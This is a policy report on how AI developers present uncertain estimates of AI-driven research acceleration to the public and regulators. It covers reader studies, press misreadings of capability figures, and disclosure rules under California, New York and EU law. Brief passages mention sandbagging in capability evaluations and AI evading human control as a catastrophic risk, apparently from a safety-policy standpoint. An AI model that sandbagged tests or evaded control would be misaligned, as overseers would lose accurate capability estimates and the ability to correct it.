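Averaging makes sense for two equally good studies of the same risk, but even the people who averaged the figures sensibly would go wrong with a realistic estimate and an upper bound, because a median and a 90th percentile are not equally likely to be near the truth. In the invented example, the point halfway between 1.5 and 2.35 is about 1.92, well above the expected value of 1.6. A reader who saw 1.5 first and gave 62% of the weight to 2.35 would arrive at about 2.03, which is over the threshold. If the order were reversed, the same reader would arrive at about 1.89. People may not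 treat research speed-ups exactly as they treat disease risks, but the order of the two numbers could plausibly change whether a reader thinks a company has crossed its threshold.

This also makes the fourth policy riskier than it looks. A company that puts a different figure first for each audience may change what each audience believes, even if every document contains the same numbers.

A lopsided range can change how people interpret the average. Viscusi and colleagues told some people that studies put the risk of a fatal cancer at 130 per million on average, with a low of 105 and a high of 135. These people treated the risk as about 130. Others heard the same average with a low of 125 and a high of 155, and on average they treated the risk as significantly higher. Ranges for AI capability also usually extend further above the central figure than below it, so readers may overestimate the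 capability even when the report states that figure clearly.

*Smoking Status* found a similar pattern in later survey data. People gave too much weight to the higher of two risk assessments, no matter who made it, especially when experts disagreed.

*Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (1999) reports that smokers gave the higher of two risk figures less weight than non-smokers did and were more likely to average the two.

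Other people may respond to conflicting figures by trusting neither. In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, Cameron (2002) asked 608 college students to forecast the average temperature in their region for 2011–2020. She showed them forecasts attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups, and let them revise their own. The students were averse to ambiguity, which in Cameron's model means that they relied more on their original opinion when the two outside forecasts were further apart. If readers of AI estimates behave the same way, a very wide gap between the realistic estimate and the upper bound will leave many of them believing what they believed before.

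Some readers also misunderstand what kind of number they are given. *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1994), funded by the EPA, tested whether explaining uncertainty helped the public, as many officials assumed. In one experiment, 180 people each read an invented news story about a chemical leaking from a waste site. Some stories gave a single cancer risk, such as 1 in 1,000, and others added that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to ten times that figure. Only 92 people correctly answered both basic questions about the estimate, even though they could look back at the story. Among people whose story gave a single risk and who noticed it, 48% said it was a range.

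Johnson and Slovic suspected that a second number had caused the confusion. For comparison, every story mentioned that an American has about a 1 in 4 chance of getting cancer from any cause, and readers may have taken the two numbers as the ends of a range. A realistic estimate and an upper bound look much more like the ends of a range. Readers who make this mistake will assume the realistic estimate is the lowest plausible value, although in the invented example the truth has an even chance of being lower.

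Among the 92 people who had understood their story, 34% of those who saw a range rated the risk as high, compared with 14% of those who saw a single figure. Johnson and Slovic thought people who saw the range might have focused on its top end, which was ten times the main estimate. The ranges also affected how honest and competent the agency seemed, but not consistently across experiments.

A range leaves readers to guess which values inside it are most likely, and *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people make very different assumptions about this. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motives and worldviews affected how they interpreted an ambiguous range, and that differences in numerical skill and reasoning ability didn't explain the effect. In Johnson and Slovic's discussion groups,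 one participant ignored the possibility of zero risk and went straight to the worst case, while another remarked that the zero would reassure anyone who didn't want to worry. Similarly, someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate could settle on 1.5, and someone who fears them could settle on 2.35.

The effect that Dieckmann and colleagues found was weaker when they made the correct interpretation clear. A developer could write, "Values near 1.5 are much more likely than values near 2.35." A bell curve may also help. When Johnson and Slovic showed one to a discussion group, most members found it more useful than a simple bar, which had made every value look equally likely, though a few found the curve confusing.

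Publishing a range can also put a company at a disadvantage. Viscusi and Gayer describe an experiment in which most judges recommended selling a drug with a well-known risk rather than one with a lower but uncertain risk. A developer that publishes a wide range could therefore look more dangerous than a rival that publishes a single number, even if the rival's model is more capable. Companies would have less reason to fear this if they all had to report in the same form.

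*The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) found that people who judged a forecast after the event tended to blame its source less, and find the source more credible, if the forecast had given a range instead of a single probability. Less blame could encourage forecasters to be honest, but it also rewards ranges so wide that they can hardly turn out wrong. A company's forecasting record should therefore show how wide its ranges were as well as how often they were right.

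### When to publish both

Publishing both estimates is most useful when they fall on opposite sides of a threshold, because a developer that publishes only one is in effect deciding whether the threshold has been crossed by choosing the figure. It is less useful when both lead to the same decision. If the upper bound is 1.6, the threshold is 2 and the elicitation was thorough, the developer can state in its safety report that the speed-up is below 1.6 even under generous conditions.

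Both estimates must measure the same quantity if they are published side by side. Anthropic's spring 2026 figures, 4 for staff output and below 2 for overall progress, measure different things, but readers could mistake them for an upper bound and a realistic estimate of the same thing.

The experiments suggest that the report should start with the probability of being over the threshold, since readers can't reliably work it out from the two estimates. The upper bound should come next and the realistic estimate last, because people tend to give extra weight to the last figure they read, and the upper bound already attracts more attention than it deserves. The report should also give each estimate's conditions and range, and say that the two estimates are not the ends of a single range. No one has tested this layout on estimates of AI capability, but a developer could do so cheaply by showing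 drafts to a few hundred people and asking what they think the company has found.

If a company also wants a different lead figure for each audience, it should explain the choice at the top of each document. For example, it could write in a filing that it leads with the upper bound because missing a dangerous capability would do more harm than a false alarm. Readers who weigh those harms differently would then know to look further down for the other estimate.

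If the gap between the two estimates is very wide, the developer should do more testing before publishing both. If a report said that AI speeds up research by somewhere between 1.2 and 12 times, almost every reader could find a figure in that range to agree with. The developer should report the results with and without the condition that causes most of the gap. If it can't estimate even roughly how likely the higher figure is, it should call that figure a scenario and describe what would have to happen for it to come true.

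## Reporting to the public

A developer that publishes both estimates with their ranges still can't control which number reaches the public. Most people will see one figure in a news story or a post, without the accompanying text. METR's graph of time horizons is the best-known case. In early 2026, MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, predicted in the article that people would drop the caveats because of the hype, whatever METR did.

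The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that by April, optimists were using METR's graph to claim that machines with most human skills were close, while people worried about AI safety were using it as evidence of coming catastrophe. It also reports that chief executives had changed their companies' strategies because of the graph. METR never offered the graph as a measure of how many jobs AI could take over.

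### Three ways to misread a time horizon

Kwa listed the common errors himself in a January note for METR (2026). One is to think that a model with a 16-hour horizon can work alone for 16 hours. The 16 hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task, and models usually finish much faster. In an example from Anthropic's own work, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days.

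In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 "agent-workdays" per researcher per day, which sounds like three days of research output. OpenAI calculated the figure by adding up the hours its agents ran and dividing by eight. As the newsletter The Rundown AI explained, this measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. The total includes hours that agents spend on dead ends.

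Another error is to treat a 50% success rate as reliable. How useful that rate is depends on whether someone checks the work, as the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out. A researcher can run the agent, keep the good results and discard the rest, but a company that sends the output straight to customers may need a success rate of 95% to 99.9%.

Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and checking the result takes 2 hours. The person has to check every result and do the whole task themselves when the agent fails, so the average is 2 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 hours, a saving of 6. If checking takes 8 hours, the saving disappears. A time horizon doesn't measure checking time. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in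 more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

Readers also mistake small gaps between models' scores for real differences. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and that the original suite had just 14 tasks of that length. Solving one more of those tasks raised a model's score on them by 7 percentage points. When METR (2026) corrected its calculation in March, some horizons changed by as much as many of the leads that people argue about online.

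### One figure from source to headline

Anthropic's June 2026 essay gives its figure of 8 times as much code in two places. The opening gives it per quarter, compared with 2021–2025, without a caveat. Much further down, the essay gives it per day, compared with 2024, followed by a warning that the figure overstates the gain in productivity.

Some journalists kept the warning and others left it out. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* put it in the same sentence as the figure, so a brief news story has room for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quoted it under a subheading about how unclear the real gain was. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* left it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also left it out and called the productivity gains "stark".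 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* omitted it too, but gave readers other reasons for caution, noting that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic had filed to go public days earlier.

| Outlet | "8 times as much code" per | Compared with | Kept the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, in Fortune | Quarter | Before 2025 | No |
| Tom's Hardware | Quarter | 2021–2025 | No |
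| The Next Web | Quarter in the summary, day in the text | 2024 | No |
| The Decoder | Day | 2024 | Yes |
| HotHardware | Day | 2024 | Yes |

Both outlets that kept the warning used the version of the figure that appears directly above it in the essay, while both that used only the opening version left the warning out. Five articles can't prove much, and The Next Web dropped the warning even though it also used the later version. But a developer loses nothing by putting the caveat in the first sentence that contains the number.

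Some errors in the press coverage came from Anthropic's own wording. METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Anthropic wrote that METR had found the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, a misreading Kwa had warned against five months earlier. The Decoder repeated the phrase, and The Next Web changed it to "sustain work". Anthropic also described the horizon as the length of tasks that models can "reliably" complete, and gave the 50% success rate only in a footnote. HotHardware, The Decoder and The Next Web all repeated "reliably" without the footnote.

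### Ranges, hedges and trust

Evidence suggests that developers who admit uncertainty will lose little of the public's trust, provided they put numbers on the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with the uncertainty given as a numeric range, described in words, or left out. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was described in words.

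Kerr and colleagues later surveyed 10,519 people in several countries about COVID-19 statistics, at a time when the figures were more contentious. Adding a numeric range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. Telling people that a figure was uncertain, without saying by how much, could lower trust in both the number and the source, although the effect varied between countries.

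One plausible reason is that a vague hedge leaves readers to guess how wrong the estimate is. For example, Anthropic commented that its staff's fourfold estimate was probably "somewhat" too high, which could mean the company believes the true figure is 3.5 or 2. If it thinks the figure is between 2 and 4, it should publish that range.

These results may not carry over fully to AI. Most of the figures were the sort that public bodies publish, and a statistics office, unlike an AI developer, isn't selling the thing it measures. The ranges around AI capability estimates can also be very wide. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, and some readers may conclude that nobody knows anything, which would be partly right. Readers should trust a number less when it is uncertain, so a developer should worry more about whether they understand the range than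 about whether they still like the company.

Press coverage can also include an estimate's range. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that, by METR's measurement, Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR had supplied the interval in a form short enough to fit into half a sentence. The article added that METR had not run a controlled experiment.

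Specialist readers sometimes respond well when a company discloses bad news. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the August 2026 edition left him with a moderately better view overall, assuming the company wasn't hiding the worst, because it had disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself. He is one commentator with a long record of reading such documents, and the wider public may react differently.

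### What "low" means

Most people who hear about a risk report will hear a word such as "low", not a number. People give these words very different meanings. Sherman Kent, a US intelligence analyst, described in 1964 how his colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied how people in 24 countries understood the probability terms in reports by the UN's climate panel. The panel had defined each term, with "very unlikely" meaning a chance below 10%, but readers tended to put the chances closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

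"Low" in a risk report is even harder to interpret, because it describes a level of risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A 5% chance is low for rain but not for a catastrophe.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating covers the risk that a model trusted with important work pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Axios explained in its opening lines that the risk was still low, only not as low as before. The headline was also accurate, but someone who read only the headline would have learned that risks were rising, but not from what level or by how much.

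According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage led on the same rating. The Next Web led instead on an eleven-month period when the filters were off. That was a concrete failure with a count and a duration, whereas the rating had changed by one word.

A change in a risk label is a poor guide to how much the risk has changed. Suppose "very low" means a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and "low" means anything from there up to 1 in 100. A rise from 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000 changes the label and makes the news, but a ninetyfold rise from 1.1 to 99 in 10,000 leaves the label the same.

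Something like the second case may have happened with automated research, though surely not on that scale. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that two of the report's four risks had risen, neither of them above "low", while automated research stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because the company's best tests had saturated. A loss of conviction doesn't make headlines. Even the earlier rating is unclear, since METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the February conclusion on automated research as "very low", not "low". A casual reader is unlikely to notice a change if two expert readers report different labels.

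Anthropic has sometimes added a comparison, as when it rated the overall risk in one assessment as "Very low, but higher than for" earlier models. Readers then at least knew the direction of change. A better label would also include a numeric band, even a wide one, and a statement of how sure the company was. If the company can't defend any band, it should say that its rating is only a ranking against its own earlier ratings, so that readers can still use it without mistaking it for a probability.

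### A profile in place of one number

Some misreadings come from using a single figure for an ability that varies across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) instead estimated how often the company's agents finished different kinds of work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates.

| Work that researchers handed to agents | Finished without human help | Earlier figure |
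|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October | 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October | 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, 1 August to 18 October | None given |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25%, 1 August to 18 October | None given |

According to the last two rows, people can mostly trust the assistant to watch a training run overnight, but it usually needs help with the code that serves customers. A reader who saw only the 46% might think it succeeds about half the time at everything.

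The rising figures should be interpreted with care. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. A change in the mix of tasks can greatly affect the overall success rate. Suppose agents always finish 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the work, the overall rate is 0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25, or about 36%. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and raise monitoring to two fifths, the rate climbs to about 47%, although the agents haven't improved. The agents surely improved between March and October, but the headline doubling doesn't show by how much. A developer could separate the two effects by also reporting the October result with March's mix of tasks.

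The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They presumably keep much of the work they expect an agent to get wrong, so the figure doesn't apply to research as a whole. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment, which doesn't appear in any of the four rows.

Comparisons between companies are even more likely to mislead. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. The 26% is a share of all Anthropic's research work, weighted by human working time and based partly on ratings by Claude itself. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that OpenAI is well ahead.

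TechRadar's article on the profile, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), carried different headlines in different places. One led with the 46%, and another contrasted the 79% with the weak results in core software engineering. The second gives readers a much better picture in about the same number of words, and the reporter could write it only because OpenAI had published the profile's individual rows.

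The same page still contains errors. According to its description, agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks. OpenAI had estimated that agents finished 25% without human intervention, and the other 75% can include tasks that succeeded after a researcher stepped in. One headline put top researchers' "compute bills" at $23,000 a day. That figure values the 90th percentile of use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, not at what the company pays. The page's phrase "up to $23,000" is also wrong, because a tenth of researchers used more. OpenAI could have prevented the first error by adding a column for tasks finished with some help.

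### A specimen summary

Take again the invented developer whose capability threshold is a research speed-up of 2. Its draft summary for a system card might read:

> Our new model can work on its own for 10 hours, an hour longer than its predecessor, and completes more than half of the research tasks we give it. Our engineers now ship 6 times as much code as in 2024. We assess the risk from automated research as low.

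Every clause has something behind it, and nearly every clause invites one of the errors above. A revision could use the same evidence:

> AI has probably not yet doubled the speed of our research, but we think there is about a 1 in 5 chance that it has, and we would treat the risk differently if so. Our best estimate is that research is 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. Under generous assumptions the estimate is 2.35 times, with a 1 in 10 chance that the true figure is higher. On programming tests, the new model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, though it usually finishes or fails much sooner than that. Because we had few long tasks, the figure could be anywhere from 4 to 40 hours, so we can't tell whether this model is better than the last one. Real work is messier than our tests, and the model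 does worse at it. Between August and October, it finished without help 80% of the monitoring jobs our researchers gave it, but only 25% of the jobs that involved writing code to serve customers. Researchers choose which jobs to give it, so these are not shares of all our research. We rate the risk of a catastrophe from automated research over the next year as low, meaning a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. We gave the same rating six months ago but are less sure of it now, because the model passes nearly all our tests.

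The revision is more than four times as long as the draft, but a journalist will still use only a sentence or two, so the first sentence has to make sense on its own. It gives both the threshold and the probability. The revision omits the code figure, which was the most quotable number in the draft but the least informative. The developer can report it further down, with its caveat in the same sentence. Some companies will dislike publishing any probability of catastrophe and may reasonably object that the number is partly guesswork, but the word "low" relies on the same guesswork and makes it harder to see.

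### Testing it on readers

A developer doesn't have to rely on its own writers to judge whether the revision works. It could recruit 400 people who don't work in AI, show half of them each version at random, and ask questions that the evidence can settle:

- If you gave this model a job that takes an expert 10 hours, would you expect it to succeed?
- How long would the model take?
- Is it better than the previous model?
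- Has the company crossed its threshold, and how sure are you?
- Out of 10,000 years like the next one, in how many would you expect a catastrophe?

The first four questions need an option for "the summary doesn't let me tell", which is the right answer to some of them. With 200 people per version, the developer can measure the difference in correct answers to within about 10 percentage points. It should set the pass mark in advance and keep it realistic, since only about half of Johnson and Slovic's readers got both basic questions right. The developer can also usefully ask how far people trust the company, but it should count a version that raises trust and lowers understanding as a failure.

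The second test simulates press coverage. The developer asks a few dozen people, ideally including working journalists, to write a headline and two sentences from each version, then shows only those to a new group and asks the same questions. If the new group thinks the model can work alone for 10 hours, the developer can find the phrase that misled them and rewrite it before the system card comes out.

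## Reporting to regulators

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now govern most of what leading developers must tell regulators about dangerous capabilities. None of them requires developers to report a range or an upper bound for AI research capability, so developers largely decide how much uncertainty to disclose to regulators.

Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These rules may change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws.

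### California

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They have to produce two kinds of document:

- A public transparency report, no later than the release of each new or substantially modified model. It summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough.
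- A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. The company sends it to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

The confidential summary matters more for AI research capability, because companies can use their best models for research before releasing them, or without ever releasing them.

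However, faster AI research is not itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Automated research could lead to any of these, and a company's own framework may include a threshold for automated research. But a company could apparently comply with the law without stating how much AI speeds up its research.

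The law also doesn't specify what form the summaries must take. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for disclosure. A one-sentence summary of a 100-page assessment, such as "We assess the risk as low", could therefore be legal.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. These bans aren't limited to public statements, so they appear to cover the confidential summaries too. A statement doesn't break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum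 penalty is $1 million per violation.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The confidential summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information.

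The law requires the office to review reports of safety incidents but does not require it to review the quarterly summaries. The office's annual public report, due from 2027, also covers only incidents. The office could therefore leave a summary unread without breaking the law.

### New York

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ban on misleading statements and the redaction rules.

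New York's regulator will have more power, though. Companies will send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has to agree to any schedule other than every three months. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas SB 53 expressly allows this only for incident reports and reports from employees. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

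The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably require ranges and upper bounds without a new law.

The act's exemption from public-records requests refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The drafters probably copied California's structure and then moved the duty. Lawmakers could easily fix this, and should, because companies will put less in their filings if they doubt that the filings are confidential.

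### The European Union

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose whether to sign, describes how to do this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, following the Code creates a presumption that a company is complying with the Act, although under the Code this is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

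Unlike SB 53, the Code's Safety and Security chapter explicitly mentions automated AI research. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a possible source of systemic risk, and it covers the danger that humans lose control of AI that creates or improves other AI.

Companies that sign must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the market. Companies may redact it only where national security laws require them to. Several parts of the report bear on AI research capability:

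- how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods of elicitation and scoring, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- an estimate of how likely and how severe each systemic risk is
- a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks with the model fully elicited
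- the reasons the company considers the risks acceptable, its safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including help from other AI

The Code requires testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, so that they don't underestimate the model, and to guard against sandbagging. At a minimum, they must match the skill of likely misusers and the conditions in which people will use the model, such as its tools and scaffold. Testing under both sets of conditions would give a developer much of what it needs for an upper-bound estimate and a realistic one.

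For AI research, the people who can get the most out of a model are usually the developer's own staff, so testing it only as skilfully as criminals could use it is too low a standard. A developer should test with the best scaffold its researchers have.

The Code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its September evaluation, though the Code's 20 days include time to design the tests and analyse the results.

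The rules on uncertainty are looser. A company can express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood and severity, or a probability distribution, so numerical ranges are optional. It must apply a safety margin that accounts for poor elicitation, later improvements in the model and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It could meet this requirement without publishing or filing any probabilities.

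Companies must separately estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. For AI research capability, this forecast may be more useful to a regulator than the current figure because it indicates how long the regulator has to prepare.

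A Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company that uses its best research model only internally may not have to submit one for that model. The plans in an earlier model's report might contain some information about it. The American summaries cover internal use directly, but in far less detail.

Companies must update the report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Giving a released model new tools or more computing power could require an update. Companies must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when a better model will replace the current one within a month. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

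Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the AI Act to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

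The European Commission has broad formal powers. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its access can include a model's weights, source code and everything that the company's own employees can use. The Commission can make a company switch off logs that would record what the Commission's testers are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no comparable right to test a model.

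The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

| Document | Who receives it | How often | Public? | Ranges or upper bounds required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
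| California transparency report | Everyone | With each new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions | No |
| California internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | No | No |
| New York transparency report (from 2027) | Everyone | With each new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions | No |
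| New York internal-use summary (from 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | No | No, but the office can add requirements |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | At release, after material changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models | No | Ranges are optional; the company must compare risks with safeguards against risks with full elicitation |
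| EU public summary | Everyone | With the Model Report and its updates, where necessary for managing systemic risk | Yes, with removals | No |

### How a regulator can misread a figure

An official may take a realistic estimate below the threshold as clearance. The invented developer's realistic estimate is 1.5, below its threshold of 2, but there is a 21% chance that it has crossed. One such filing looks fairly reassuring, but a regulator supervises several companies. If five send the same filing and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one has crossed is 1 − 0.79^5, or about 69%. The chance is lower if the companies share sources of error, such as a flawed test they all rely on. Either way, an official who records all five only as "below threshold" loses the most important information in the filings, the probability that each company has crossed.

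The estimate also goes out of date. Suppose the developer's realistic estimate rises by 10% each quarter and its uncertainty stays the same. The chance that it has crossed the threshold rises from 21% to 29% after three months and 39% after six. An official who relies on a six-month-old filing would be using roughly half the current probability.

The opposite mistake is to treat an upper bound as an admission that the company has crossed its threshold. An official who reads the developer's upper bound of 2.35 this way will be wrong about four times in five.

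Officials may also compare figures from different developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's elicitation standard. One entry describes flexible token limits in hacking tests and results counted over five attempts in some weapons tests. For the same model, a company that counts single runs would report a 20% success rate, while one that counts any success in five independent attempts could report 67%.

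The Commission could compare two models fairly by running both itself with the same scaffold, limits and scoring. State regulators could ask each company for one result under shared conditions alongside its own preferred result. They would also need to check whether a company has changed its threshold between filings, since a change would make "still below threshold" mean little.

Evidence on how officials read uncertain figures is indirect. Kent's intelligence analysts attached odds ranging from 20% to 80% to the same phrase, and most judges in an experiment described by Viscusi and Gayer preferred a known risk to a lower but uncertain one. Neither case concerned AI. A regulator could test how its own staff react by giving them two versions of an invented filing, one with a range and one without, and asking what action they would take.

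### What the developer stands to lose

A high upper bound can hurt the company that reports it. If one of its models later contributes to a disaster, the victims' lawyers could cite the filing as evidence that the company foresaw the danger. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave duties under other laws in place, so a company can't rely on having filed the right documents as a defense.

The figure can also make the company's own rules harder to satisfy. In California and New York, a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework breaks the law, so if its upper bound is above its threshold, it may have to explain why it didn't act. Under the EU Code, a company can go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable after applying a safety margin, so a high upper bound could delay a release.

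A company can most easily avoid reporting a high upper bound by not calculating one. SB 53 requires companies to summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but a company that never tested its model under generous conditions has no upper bound to summarise. The EU's elicitation standard is a better safeguard, because a company that barely tried to get good results from its model would not be following the Code.

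Understating a risk is legally dangerous too. Suppose the invented developer files only "1.5 times, below our threshold", while its internal documents include an estimated 21% chance that it has crossed the threshold. The statement is true, but the attorney general could argue that it is misleading. The company could reply that it acted in good faith and that 1.5 was its best estimate. It isn't obvious who would win. The company would be in a much stronger position if it had also filed the 21% figure, whether or not it later turned out to have crossed the threshold.

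Concealment is riskier because employees can report it. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and those staff may well include the people who calculated the 21%.

The penalties in California are a weak deterrent. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that counts as a large developer. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. But SB 53 also doesn't let the state block a release, so a company that honestly reports a high figure faces few direct legal consequences. In the EU, both the fines and the possible consequences of honest reporting are larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, but the Commission could also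 respond to an alarming report by restricting the company's model.

Supporters of confidential reporting argue, reasonably, that it eases some of these worries because a company has less reason to leave out its upper bound if competitors, journalists and investors can't see the filing. California's legislators moved the internal-use assessments from public to confidential reporting while amending SB 53. Anthropic's August risk report also fits this argument, since the private version gave a central estimate that the public version left out.

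Confidentiality makes fuller disclosure easier but doesn't require it, so a company can still send a vague summary. The public-records exemptions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act also don't mention lawsuits, so a court might still order a company to hand over its own copy. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from correcting errors in a filing. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, an error that an emergency-services office with no AI specialists could easily miss.

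The best arrangement is probably a confidential filing with a fixed format. Every company would have to complete the same fields, so a company that gave an upper bound would no longer stand out for its honesty. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to try this first.

### A specimen filing

The invented developer could send the summary below to any of these regulators, with its full assessment attached. The main estimates are the same as in its public summary, and most of the additions are what a regulator needs to check the conclusion or decide when to look again. The summary includes a like-for-like comparison with the last filing, because a change of method can look like a change in the model. It also states the probability at which the developer will act, so the regulator knows what "probably not crossed" commits the developer to.

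| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | We have probably not crossed our threshold, which is AI making our research twice as fast as it would be without AI. We think there is a 21% chance that we have. If we are underestimating our uncertainty, the chance could be 28%. |
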